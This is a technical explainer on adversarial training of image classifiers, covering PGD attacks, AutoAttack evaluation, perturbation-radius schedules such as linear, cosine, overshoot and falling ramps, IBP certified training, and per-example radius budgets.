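# Scheduling the maximum perturbation radius over the epochs of adversarial training

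## Adversarial training and its perturbation radius

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. An algorithm alters each training example to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered version. The perturbation radius, $\epsilon$, limits how far the altered example may lie from the original. Most recipes keep the radius constant across epochs (passes through the training data). A schedule changes it from epoch to epoch, and some methods also vary it between examples.

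### Adversarial examples and the epsilon-ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a pair of panda pictures that look the same to a human. The network labels the original correctly but misclassifies the altered copy, which is called an adversarial example.

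A classifier $f$ scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. For an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of numbers) with correct label $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$, with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, for which $f$ picks a class other than $y$. The epsilon-ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

What "distance" means depends on the norm. Most of this literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm ("l-infinity"), which is simply the largest absolute entry of the list:

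$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Under this norm, the limit applies to each number separately, so an attacker can change every number by the full $\epsilon$ at once. The "ball" is therefore a cube (a square for an image of two pixels).

A common radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides these by 255 before passing them to the network. A radius of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Attacks also clip the result to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, so a red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. Although each change is small, the attacker can make many of them. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs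 in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the attacker 3,072 values to change.

The radius is 8 rather than 80 because the perturbation must be small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey one, which no classifier could get right.

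### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class; it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same problem with an attacker placed inside it:

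$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the network fixed and searches within the radius for the perturbation that gives the highest loss on a single example, which is the problem of attacking the network. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. If $\epsilon = 0$, no perturbation is allowed and the problem reduces to ordinary training. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from this special case.

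In practice, the inner problem is solved only approximately. The training program takes a small batch of examples, searches for a perturbation of each that gives a high loss, and updates the parameters as if the perturbed examples were ordinary data. This update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks in use are not differentiable everywhere and the search finds only approximate maxima. The better support is that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments.

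### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual search for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its forerunner is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which makes a single jump of size $\epsilon$. PGD takes several smaller steps, normally from a random starting point inside the ball, and repeats this update:

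$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon \Big[ \delta^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big( \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y) \big) \Big]$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the projection clips each entry of the perturbation to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.

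Take an image of two grey pixels with values 100 and 200, a radius of 8 and a step size of 2, all on the 0–255 scale. Suppose the search starts at the random perturbation (+1, +3), and in the first three steps the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. These steps move the perturbation to (+3, +1), then (+5, −1), then (+7, −3). The fourth update works as follows.

1. The gradient at the current point, where the pixels are 107 and 197, is, say, (0.40, −0.02). Its signs are (+1, −1). The second entry is twenty times smaller than the first, but this makes no difference to the step.
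2. A step of 2 along those signs gives (+9, −5).
3. The first entry now exceeds the radius, so the projection cuts +9 back to +8. The second is within bounds and stays at −5.

The pixels are now 108 and 195. The first is at the boundary of the cube and will stay there as long as its gradient is positive, while the second can still move. With the same start and signs but a radius of 4, the projection would have acted much sooner, and four steps would have ended at (+4, −4).

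The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty steps. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so more steps take more computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

To test how good the maxima found by PGD are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. However, restarting one method cannot show what a different method would find, and this limitation turned out to matter for measuring robustness.

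### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy, also called natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Since the radius includes a perturbation of zero, true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The gap between them is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a perturbation within $\epsilon$ can make it misclassify.

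A network without any defence loses nearly all its accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) tested an undefended network that scored 95.08% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under PGD-20 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a lower clean accuracy, 87.3%, but scored 45.8% under PGD-20.

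Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known variant of adversarial training. Its objective adds a weighted consistency term to the ordinary loss on the clean input. This term measures how much the predictions for the clean and perturbed inputs differ, so the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the label. A larger weight favours robustness over clean accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%.

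All these robust accuracy figures depend on the attack. Computing robust accuracy exactly would require ruling out adversarial examples at every point in the ball, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, their public benchmark, is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack gives one that is too high. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

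More steps do not always help, because PGD can fail in a way that has nothing to do with effort. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ for the resulting probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, all the other $p_i$ are close to 0, and every term in the gradient nearly vanishes. Computer arithmetic can then round the gradient to exactly zero, so its sign gives PGD no direction to step in. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand is enough to cause this, and it doesn't change the network's decisions because the highest score is still the highest. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published defence whose gradients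 were almost all zero and divided its scores by a constant, after which PGD began to work again. This kind of failure, in which gradient-based attacks stop finding adversarial examples that still exist, is called gradient masking.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, which has since become the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy;
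- the same search with a loss in which the scale of the scores cancels out;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with it and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. In the most extreme CIFAR-10 case, a model had 89.48% robust accuracy under the first attack alone and 0.00% under all four.

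Models from plain adversarial training hold up much better than that. The TRADES network with 56.61% under PGD-20 had 53.08% under AutoAttack, a loss of three and a half points. But PGD can still overestimate the robustness of such models. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. The other scored 28.72% under PGD-10 but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, so someone choosing between them by PGD would have picked the less robust network. At those settings, seven runs in ten showed signs of masking, but none did when the consistency weight was doubled from 3 to 6. AutoAttack results are therefore much stronger evidence than PGD results alone that one way of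 training beats another.

### Training radius and test radius

So far $\epsilon$ has stood for both the test radius and the training radius. The test radius is part of the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do, so the trainer cannot change it. RobustBench sets it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The training radius is the $\epsilon$ in the min-max objective during training, and the trainer may raise or lower it freely.

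Robust accuracies at different test radii are not comparable, because a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and more, which gives an attack more ways to succeed. Croce and Hein tested a classifier called JEM-10 under AutoAttack and found robust accuracy of 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. A fair comparison of training radii therefore needs a fixed test radius. Ye and colleagues vary the radius during training and attack every finished model at 8/255.

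The obvious choice is to keep the training radius equal to the test radius throughout training. This is a reasonable choice because the network is trained on the same problem it is tested on. It is called fixed-radius training, and it is the baseline for nearly everything that follows. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale with seven PGD steps of size 2, and most later methods, including TRADES, kept a fixed radius of about 8/255.

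That argument concerns the finished network, but for most of training the network is far from finished. In the first epoch it cannot yet tell the classes apart on clean images, and the attack already uses the full radius. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained adversarially ended up giving every input the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. This is evidence that a radius can be too large for a network's capacity, and only indirect evidence that it can be too large for an early stage of training. Ye and colleagues suspect that a constant 8/255 may be too large for a network with no robustness and too small for one that has nearly finished learning.

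## The shapes a schedule can take

A global schedule sets one radius per epoch for all training examples. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, write it as a multiple of the target radius, the radius at which the finished model should be robust:

$$\epsilon(t) = a(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}}$$

Here $t$ is the epoch (in the PGD update it was the attack step), and the multiplier $a(t)$ determines the schedule's shape. Fixed-radius training has $a(t) = 1$ throughout, and ordinary training has $a(t) = 0$.

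### Ramps that stop at the target

The simplest shape is a straight line from zero to the target, followed by a constant radius:

$$a(t) = \min\left(\frac{t}{T},\, 1\right)$$

Ye and colleagues call this LINEAR-$T$ and tried $T$ = 50, 60 and 70 in 100-epoch runs. With $T = 60$ and a target of 8/255, the radius grows by about 0.13/255 per epoch.

Liu and colleagues also use a cosine curve, which starts more gently. Their formula has a lower end $\epsilon_{\text{lo}}$, an upper end $\epsilon_{\text{hi}}$ and a period of $D$ epochs, and it clips the result so that the radius never leaves the range from zero to the target:

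$$\epsilon(t) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\epsilon_{\text{lo}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{D}\Big)(\epsilon_{\text{hi}} - \epsilon_{\text{lo}}),\; 0,\; \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right)$$

Clipping substantially changes the shape of the cosine schedule. An unclipped cosine curve is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set the ends to 0 and 16/255 with a target of 8/255, so clipping removes the upper half of the curve. The radius is therefore rising fastest when it reaches the target at epoch $D/2$, after which it stays constant. Their linear ramp has the same ends and reaches the target at the same epoch, so on CIFAR-10 the two schedules differ only in the shape of the rise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the target is 0.4 and the upper ends differ (0.6 for the cosine and 0.8 for the linear ramp). The linear ramp reaches the target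 after 50% of the period and the cosine after about 61%, so comparing them on MNIST mixes the effect of the ramp's shape with the effect of its length.

Ngnawé and colleagues delay the start of the ramp. Their schedule has two hinges, $T_1$ and $T_2$:

$$a(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

They designed this schedule for fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset learns a new task. In their 50-epoch runs, they set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$, so the network learns the task on clean images for about the first quarter of the run, trains with a rising radius for the next half, and trains at the full radius for the last quarter. Setting $T_1 = 0$ gives the linear ramp, and $T_1 = T_2 = 0$ gives fixed-radius training. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the same epoch after zero, the radius jumps from zero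 to the target at that epoch.

The linear version of Liu and colleagues' formula can produce the same two-hinge shape. If $\epsilon_{\text{lo}}$ is negative, the clip holds the radius at zero until the line crosses zero. But they set $\epsilon_{\text{lo}} = 0$ in all their experiments, so they never tested a delayed start.

### Overshoot and restart

Ye and colleagues also let the radius rise above the target for a while. Their CURIOUS-$(\gamma, T)$ schedule climbs in a straight line to $\gamma$ times the target at epoch $T$, then drops back:

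$$a(t) = \begin{cases} \gamma\, t/T & t \le T \\ 1 & t > T \end{cases} \qquad \gamma > 1$$

With a target of 8/255, $\gamma = 1.25$ gives a peak of 10/255 and $\gamma = 1.5$ gives 12/255. The linear ramp reaches the target at epoch $T/\gamma$, so CURIOUS-(1.25, 70) reaches 8/255 at epoch 56, trains above it for fourteen epochs and then drops abruptly back to it. Ye and colleagues hope that the stronger perturbations will teach the network features that also resist attacks not used in training, and that the epochs after the drop will let it readjust to the usual radius.

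Two details complicate any comparison between this shape and a plain ramp. The radius is $\gamma$ times that of LINEAR-$T$ at every epoch up to $T$, so an overshoot changes early training as well as the peak. Ye and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 60, 70 and 90, so for $T = 70$ the radius and the learning rate drop together.

Liu and colleagues restart the schedule during training. In the periodic version, $t$ counts from the last restart and $D$ is the length of the current period. Their 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs restart at epochs 100 and 150, which gives periods of 100, 50 and 50 epochs. The radius falls to zero at each restart and, with the settings above, reaches 8/255 halfway through each period, at epochs 50, 125 and 175.

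The learning rate restarts at the same time. Liu and colleagues save a copy of the network at the end of each period and combine the predictions of the three copies, so a single training run produces an ensemble. An ensemble can be more accurate than one network regardless of the radius schedule, so the proper baseline is a constant radius with the same learning-rate restarts and ensemble. They report that baseline.

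### Radii that fall or have no trend

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, run the schedule the other way:

$$\epsilon(t) = r_{\text{start}} + (r_{\text{end}} - r_{\text{start}})\,\frac{\max(t - t_{\text{start}},\, 0)}{t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}}, \qquad r_{\text{start}} > r_{\text{end}}$$

Their runs last 300 epochs. The radius stays at 8/255 until epoch 30 and then falls linearly to 0.8/255. They chose this schedule because a large radius seems to speed up convergence at the beginning, but the heavily altered images lie so far from real ones that they hurt the final accuracy.

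This does not directly contradict the case for a rising ramp, because the method has a different purpose and a much weaker attack. Chiang and colleagues want better accuracy on clean images and on naturally shifted ones, such as sketches, and they do not report robust accuracy. They train a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet, and the loss always includes a term for the clean image. They use one perturbation for the whole dataset, which they found far weaker than perturbations computed separately for each image. The radius is also defined differently. The perturbation is a sum of patterns at three scales, and the limit of 8/255 applies to each pattern before the method multiplies the coarsest by 20 and the middle one by 10. By their formula, a tile of 32 × 32 pixels can shift by as much as 160/255.

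The measured benefit is small and inconsistent. With light data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), the falling radius raised clean accuracy from 74.57% to 74.87%, while ordinary training reached 72.90%. With heavy augmentation, it lowered clean accuracy from 80.28% to 80.15%, while ordinary training reached 79.85%. Chiang and colleagues claim only an occasional benefit, and without repeated runs, differences this small could easily be noise.

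A radius can also change from epoch to epoch without rising or falling overall. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a fresh draw each epoch, with every value between zero and the target equally likely:

$$a(t) \sim U[0, 1]$$

Drawing each epoch's radius uniformly at random between zero and the target is meant to train the model directly for expected robustness, which is its average accuracy over all radii in that range. Each epoch's draw gives a one-sample estimate of that average. The mean radius is half the target, as it is on a linear ramp that lasts the whole run, but large radii can come at any time. The chance that the radius exceeds half the target in at least one of the first five epochs is 31 in 32. Ngnawé and colleagues blame these early large radii for the method's often poor results in fine-tuning.

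### Four schedules in numbers

The table gives the radius, in units of 1/255, for a run of 100 epochs with a target of 8/255. The linear ramp has $T = 60$. The cosine ramp has endpoints 0 and 16/255 and $D = 100$. The two-hinge ramp has $T_1 = 24$ and $T_2 = 74$, twice the values that Ngnawé and colleagues used for 50 epochs. The overshoot schedule is CURIOUS-(1.25, 70).

| Epoch | Linear | Cosine, clipped | Two-hinge | Overshoot |
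|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 2.14 |
| 30 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.96 | 4.29 |
| 60 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.76 | 8.57 |
| 70 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.36 | 10.00 |
| 90 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The cosine entry at epoch 60 would be 10.47 without the clip. At epoch 30 the two-hinge ramp is still near zero, while the other three schedules are at or near half the target. Averaged over the run, the radius is about 5.6 for the linear ramp, 5.4 for the cosine, 4.0 for the two-hinge ramp and 5.9 for the overshoot. All four averages, even the overshoot's, are well below the constant 8 of fixed-radius training.

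### The attack's step size

The radius limits the size of a perturbation, but PGD still has to find a damaging one within that limit, and how far it can move depends on its step size. Ye and colleagues use ten steps, each a quarter of the current radius, as do Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Ten such steps can move a pixel by up to 2.5 radii, which is enough to cross the ball from any starting point, since the ball is two radii wide. This holds at every epoch because the step size scales with the radius.

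Suppose the step size stayed at 2/255, the right value for a radius of 8/255, while the radius had only ramped up to 1/255. A single step would carry any pixel to the edge of the ball or past it, and projection would leave it on the edge. Later steps could only keep the pixel there or flip it to the opposite edge, never settle on a value in between, so most of PGD's ten steps might be wasted.

The opposite mistake, keeping a small step size as the radius grows, is probably worse. A step of 0.25/255 suits a radius of 1/255, but ten such steps move a pixel by at most 2.5/255. At a radius of 8/255, the perturbation would end close to its random starting point. As the radius rose, the training examples would contain more random noise but little extra adversarial damage. The results of comparing two schedules would then depend partly on how weak the attacks were.

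Other papers set the step size differently. For MNIST, Liu and colleagues fix it at 0.01 and run $\epsilon/0.01 + 10$ steps, which gives 20 steps at a radius of 0.1 and 50 at the target of 0.4. Ngnawé and colleagues use seven steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, so they don't have to tune it by hand. In the per-image attack that Chiang and colleagues use for comparison, the step is the radius divided by the number of steps, so the attack can move at most one radius in total, just enough to reach the edge from the centre.

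### Raising the number of steps instead of the radius

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai et al., 2018) also moves from easy adversarial examples to hard ones, but according to Ye and colleagues, it does so by increasing the number of PGD steps. A larger radius changes the min-max objective by giving the inner maximisation a larger set to search, whereas more steps bring PGD closer to the true maximum within the same set.

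Scheduling the number of attack steps can resemble scheduling the radius. If the attack starts at the centre of the ball and each step is 2/255, one step can reach only 2/255 and four steps can reach 8/255, so the number of steps limits the size of the perturbation. The resemblance mostly disappears with a random start inside the full ball, because even a one-step example may then lie nearly 8/255 from the original, although mostly in a random direction.

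Radius schedules and step-count schedules also differ in how much computation they save and how far they can move an example. A curriculum that begins with one attack step greatly reduces the computation in early epochs. A radius ramp with ten steps per attack needs as much computation at 1/255 as at 8/255, and saves some only while the radius is exactly zero and the program can skip the attack. Extra steps bring diminishing returns once the search is near a maximum, and they cannot take an example outside the ball, so only a radius schedule can overshoot, as Ye and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues' MNIST recipe raises the radius and the number of steps together, so it cannot separate their effects.

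### The ramp in certified training

Ramps are much older and more firmly established in certified training, where the goal is to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues cite the linear ramp in interval bound propagation (IBP) as early work on changing the radius during training. Liu and colleagues instead based their warm-up on the common practice of starting with a small learning rate.

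Gowal and colleagues studied IBP in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss, whereas IBP computes a value that this loss cannot exceed:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}}(\theta, x, y, \epsilon)$$

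To get this bound, IBP replaces each pixel value by the interval of values that the attacker could give it, and passes the intervals through the network. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ become

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At the input, every half-width is $\epsilon$. At the output, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. IBP takes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others, and computes the cross-entropy from these. If the correct class still wins, the prediction is proven robust for that input.

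The bound is safe but can be very loose, because it treats each interval as independent of the others. Suppose two neurons both output the same pixel value $x$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval calculation combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, and returns the range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. These errors build up from layer to layer, since the absolute values in $|W|$ prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling.

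An untrained network has not yet learned to keep its intervals narrow. At the full radius, the bounds may then be so loose that any class could score highest for almost any image, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the scores depend less on the image. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, describe the general problem that training becomes noisy and over-regularised when the enlarged set of perturbations extends across the correct decision boundary. They also found that a larger radius leaves more neurons "unstable", meaning that the bounds do not determine whether the neuron is on or off, and bounds are much looser for such neurons. A small early radius keeps the bound close to the true loss while the network learns weights for which the bound stays reasonably tight.

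The experiments in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) show how much IBP depends on a slow ramp. Gowal and colleagues had ramped the radius over 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. When the 2019 experiments raised it 2.5 times faster on MNIST, the original method failed to converge, but adding a term to the loss restored convergence. Even with the slow ramp, the verified error (the share of test images without a proof of robustness) stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs in one CIFAR-10 run at 4/255, while the ordinary test error soon fell to 0.2.

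Later recipes start with ordinary training before the ramp. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, a related method with tighter bounds, De Bartolomeis and colleagues followed published settings on CIFAR-10 and trained for 2,000 epochs, with the first 100 at zero radius and the next 800 on the ramp. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, these two phases took 500 of 600 epochs.

Shi and colleagues cut these lengths sharply in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). Their CIFAR-10 schedule takes 160 epochs, of which at most one has zero radius, and they add a regulariser to steady training during the warm-up. The radius rises exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. This keeps it lower than a fully linear ramp would at the start, when the bounds cause the most trouble.

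Current practice follows the same pattern. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) starts with ordinary cross-entropy training, then raises the radius from zero on the same ramp, exponentially for the first quarter and linearly for the rest, and holds it at the full training radius until the end. It also uses Shi and colleagues' regulariser during the ramp. Several of the methods it compares combine bounds with a PGD attack, and the rising radius applies to both the bounds and the attack.

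None of this shows that ordinary adversarial training needs a ramp. Its loss is computed on perturbations that PGD has found, so loose bounds cannot inflate it, and networks can train at a fixed radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If a small early radius helps ordinary adversarial training, it must be for some other reason.

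## One schedule for all examples, or a budget for each

A global schedule uses the same maximum perturbation radius for all images at a given epoch, but some images tolerate a much larger perturbation than others before the network misclassifies them. Per-example methods therefore give each example $i$ its own budget, $\epsilon_i$, and most set it based on how the network currently handles that example.

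### Near and far from the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's two highest scores tie. The distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary is essentially the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer:

$$d_i = \min \{\, \|\delta\|_\infty : f(x_i + \delta) \neq y_i \,\}$$

A good enough attack always succeeds if the training radius is larger than $d_i$, and no attack can succeed if it is smaller. At a fixed radius of 8/255, such an attack always pushes an image with $d_i$ = 3/255 across the boundary, while an image with $d_i$ = 30/255 barely tests the network.

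Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a uniform radius sets an impossible goal. They show a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird whose ball of radius 8/255 contains images that look like deer. A network that classifies every image in that ball as a bird must misclassify the ones that look like deer. Those images are not in the training set, so the argument depends on how they look to a person.

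*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with two classes of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at a radius of 1 finds nearly the right line. At a radius of 4 it cannot fit all the points and ends with a badly tilted line. A large radius can also hurt when the network does fit the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and attacked each version at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% at all three radii, but on test images it fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the training radius grew.

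However, $d_i$ depends on the network as well as the image. Early in training, almost every image is close to the boundary or already on the wrong side of it. A small $d_i$ may mean that the image is ambiguous, in which case a smaller radius removes a requirement that no network could meet. It may also mean that the network has not learned the image yet, in which case a smaller radius might remove training that the network needs. Most of the rules below cannot distinguish between these cases.

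### Budgets from trial attacks

Customized Adversarial Training (Customized AT), the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts every budget at zero and does the following each time an example comes up:

1. It attacks the example at radius $\epsilon_i + \eta$, where $\eta$ = 0.005, or about 1.3/255.
2. If the attack fails, it raises $\epsilon_i$ by $\eta$, up to a bound of 8/255. If the attack succeeds, it leaves $\epsilon_i$ alone.
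3. It updates the network on the perturbed example from step 1, so it needs no second attack.

An easy image's budget reaches the upper bound in seven epochs. Suppose another image stays 3/255 from the decision boundary. Its budget rises twice, to 2.55/255, and stops there because the next attack, at about 3.8/255, succeeds. The network still trains on that successful perturbation. The rule never lowers a budget, so an image that becomes harder later keeps the radius it had reached.

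Customized AT also changes the labels. Ordinary training puts all the weight of a label on the correct class. Cheng and colleagues move part of it to a random mixture $u$ of all the classes:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\, u, \qquad c = 10$$

At a budget of 8/255, label smoothing gives about 31% of the label's weight to the random mixture, on the reasoning that a network should be less certain about an image that an attack has pushed towards the boundary. The method's reported robustness depends heavily on this smoothing.

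Instance adaptive adversarial training, from Balaji and colleagues, can lower an example's budget as well as raise it. Training begins with a warm-up at a uniform 8/255, whereas a ramp starts with a small radius. The warm-up usually lasts 10 epochs, though their settings list 5 for the smaller of two networks. Without it, nearly every attack would succeed because the untrained network guesses at random, and the budgets would collapse.

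After the warm-up, the method looks up the budget stored for the example in the previous epoch and attacks the example at 1.9/255 above that value. If the attack fails, it picks this larger radius. If the attack succeeds, it tries again at the stored value and picks that if the second attack fails. If both attacks succeed, it picks 1.9/255 below the stored value without a further test. Then it moves the stored budget one tenth of the way towards its pick:

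$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\epsilon_i^{\text{stored}} + 0.1\,\epsilon_i^{\text{picked}}$$

A budget can therefore change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. For the image that stays 3/255 from the boundary, the budget would take 27 epochs to fall from 8/255 to 3/255. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, the method trains on the clean version.

A few epochs of warm-up have a lasting effect. Balaji and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 for 110 epochs and attacked it with 1,000 PGD steps. A 10-epoch warm-up raised robust accuracy from 13.71% to 24.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%.

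Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), proposed by Ding and colleagues in 2018, is designed to increase $d_i$ directly. For each correctly classified example, it finds theшortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, at least approximately, and lowers the loss at that point. The point lies at the boundary, so lowering the loss there pushes the boundary away from the example. The next search finds a larger radius, so the budget grows as the network improves. For misclassified examples, MMA uses the ordinary clean loss.

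Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, note that MMA finds this radius by bisection, which can take a lot of computation. Bisection repeatedly halves the interval between a radius that fails and one that succeeds. For an image at distance 3/255, it might try 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255, then search between the last two. MMA reaches the right radius at once, whereas instance adaptive training moves gradually towards it over many epochs. Ding and colleagues also tested PGDLS, which increases a single radius linearly for all examples.

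### Budgets from a second classifier, a margin or a direction

Data-Adaptive Adversarial Training (DAAT) uses a second classifier to judge whether an attack has gone too far. Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, train this calibration network only on clean images, because they want the boundary of a classifier that has not adapted to attacks. After each attack, they compute $s_i$, the calibration network's highest class probability minus its probability for the true class. The next budget is

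$$\epsilon_i^{\text{next}} = \min\Big\{\epsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\epsilon_i\Big\}$$

where $\rho$ is the overshoot they tolerate and $\epsilon$ is the usual fixed radius. Take a budget of 8/255 and an attacked image with $s_i$ = 0.4. If $\rho$ = 0.05, the next budget is 1/255, and if $\rho$ = 0.3, it is 6/255. If the calibration network still classifies the attacked image correctly, $s_i$ is zero and the budget goes straight to the upper bound. Budgets can thus move much faster than in instance adaptive training.

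Fakorede and colleagues skip the trial attacks and compute the budget from the clean image alone. They subtract the highest probability among the wrong classes from the probability of the correct class, which gives a margin $m_i$ between −1 and 1, and set

$$\epsilon_i = e^{\alpha m_i} \cdot 8/255$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.58, the value used for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, budgets range from about 4.5/255 for a confidently wrong answer to 14.3/255 for a confidently right one. The formula applies only from epoch 81 of 110, and every example has a radius of 4/255 before then.

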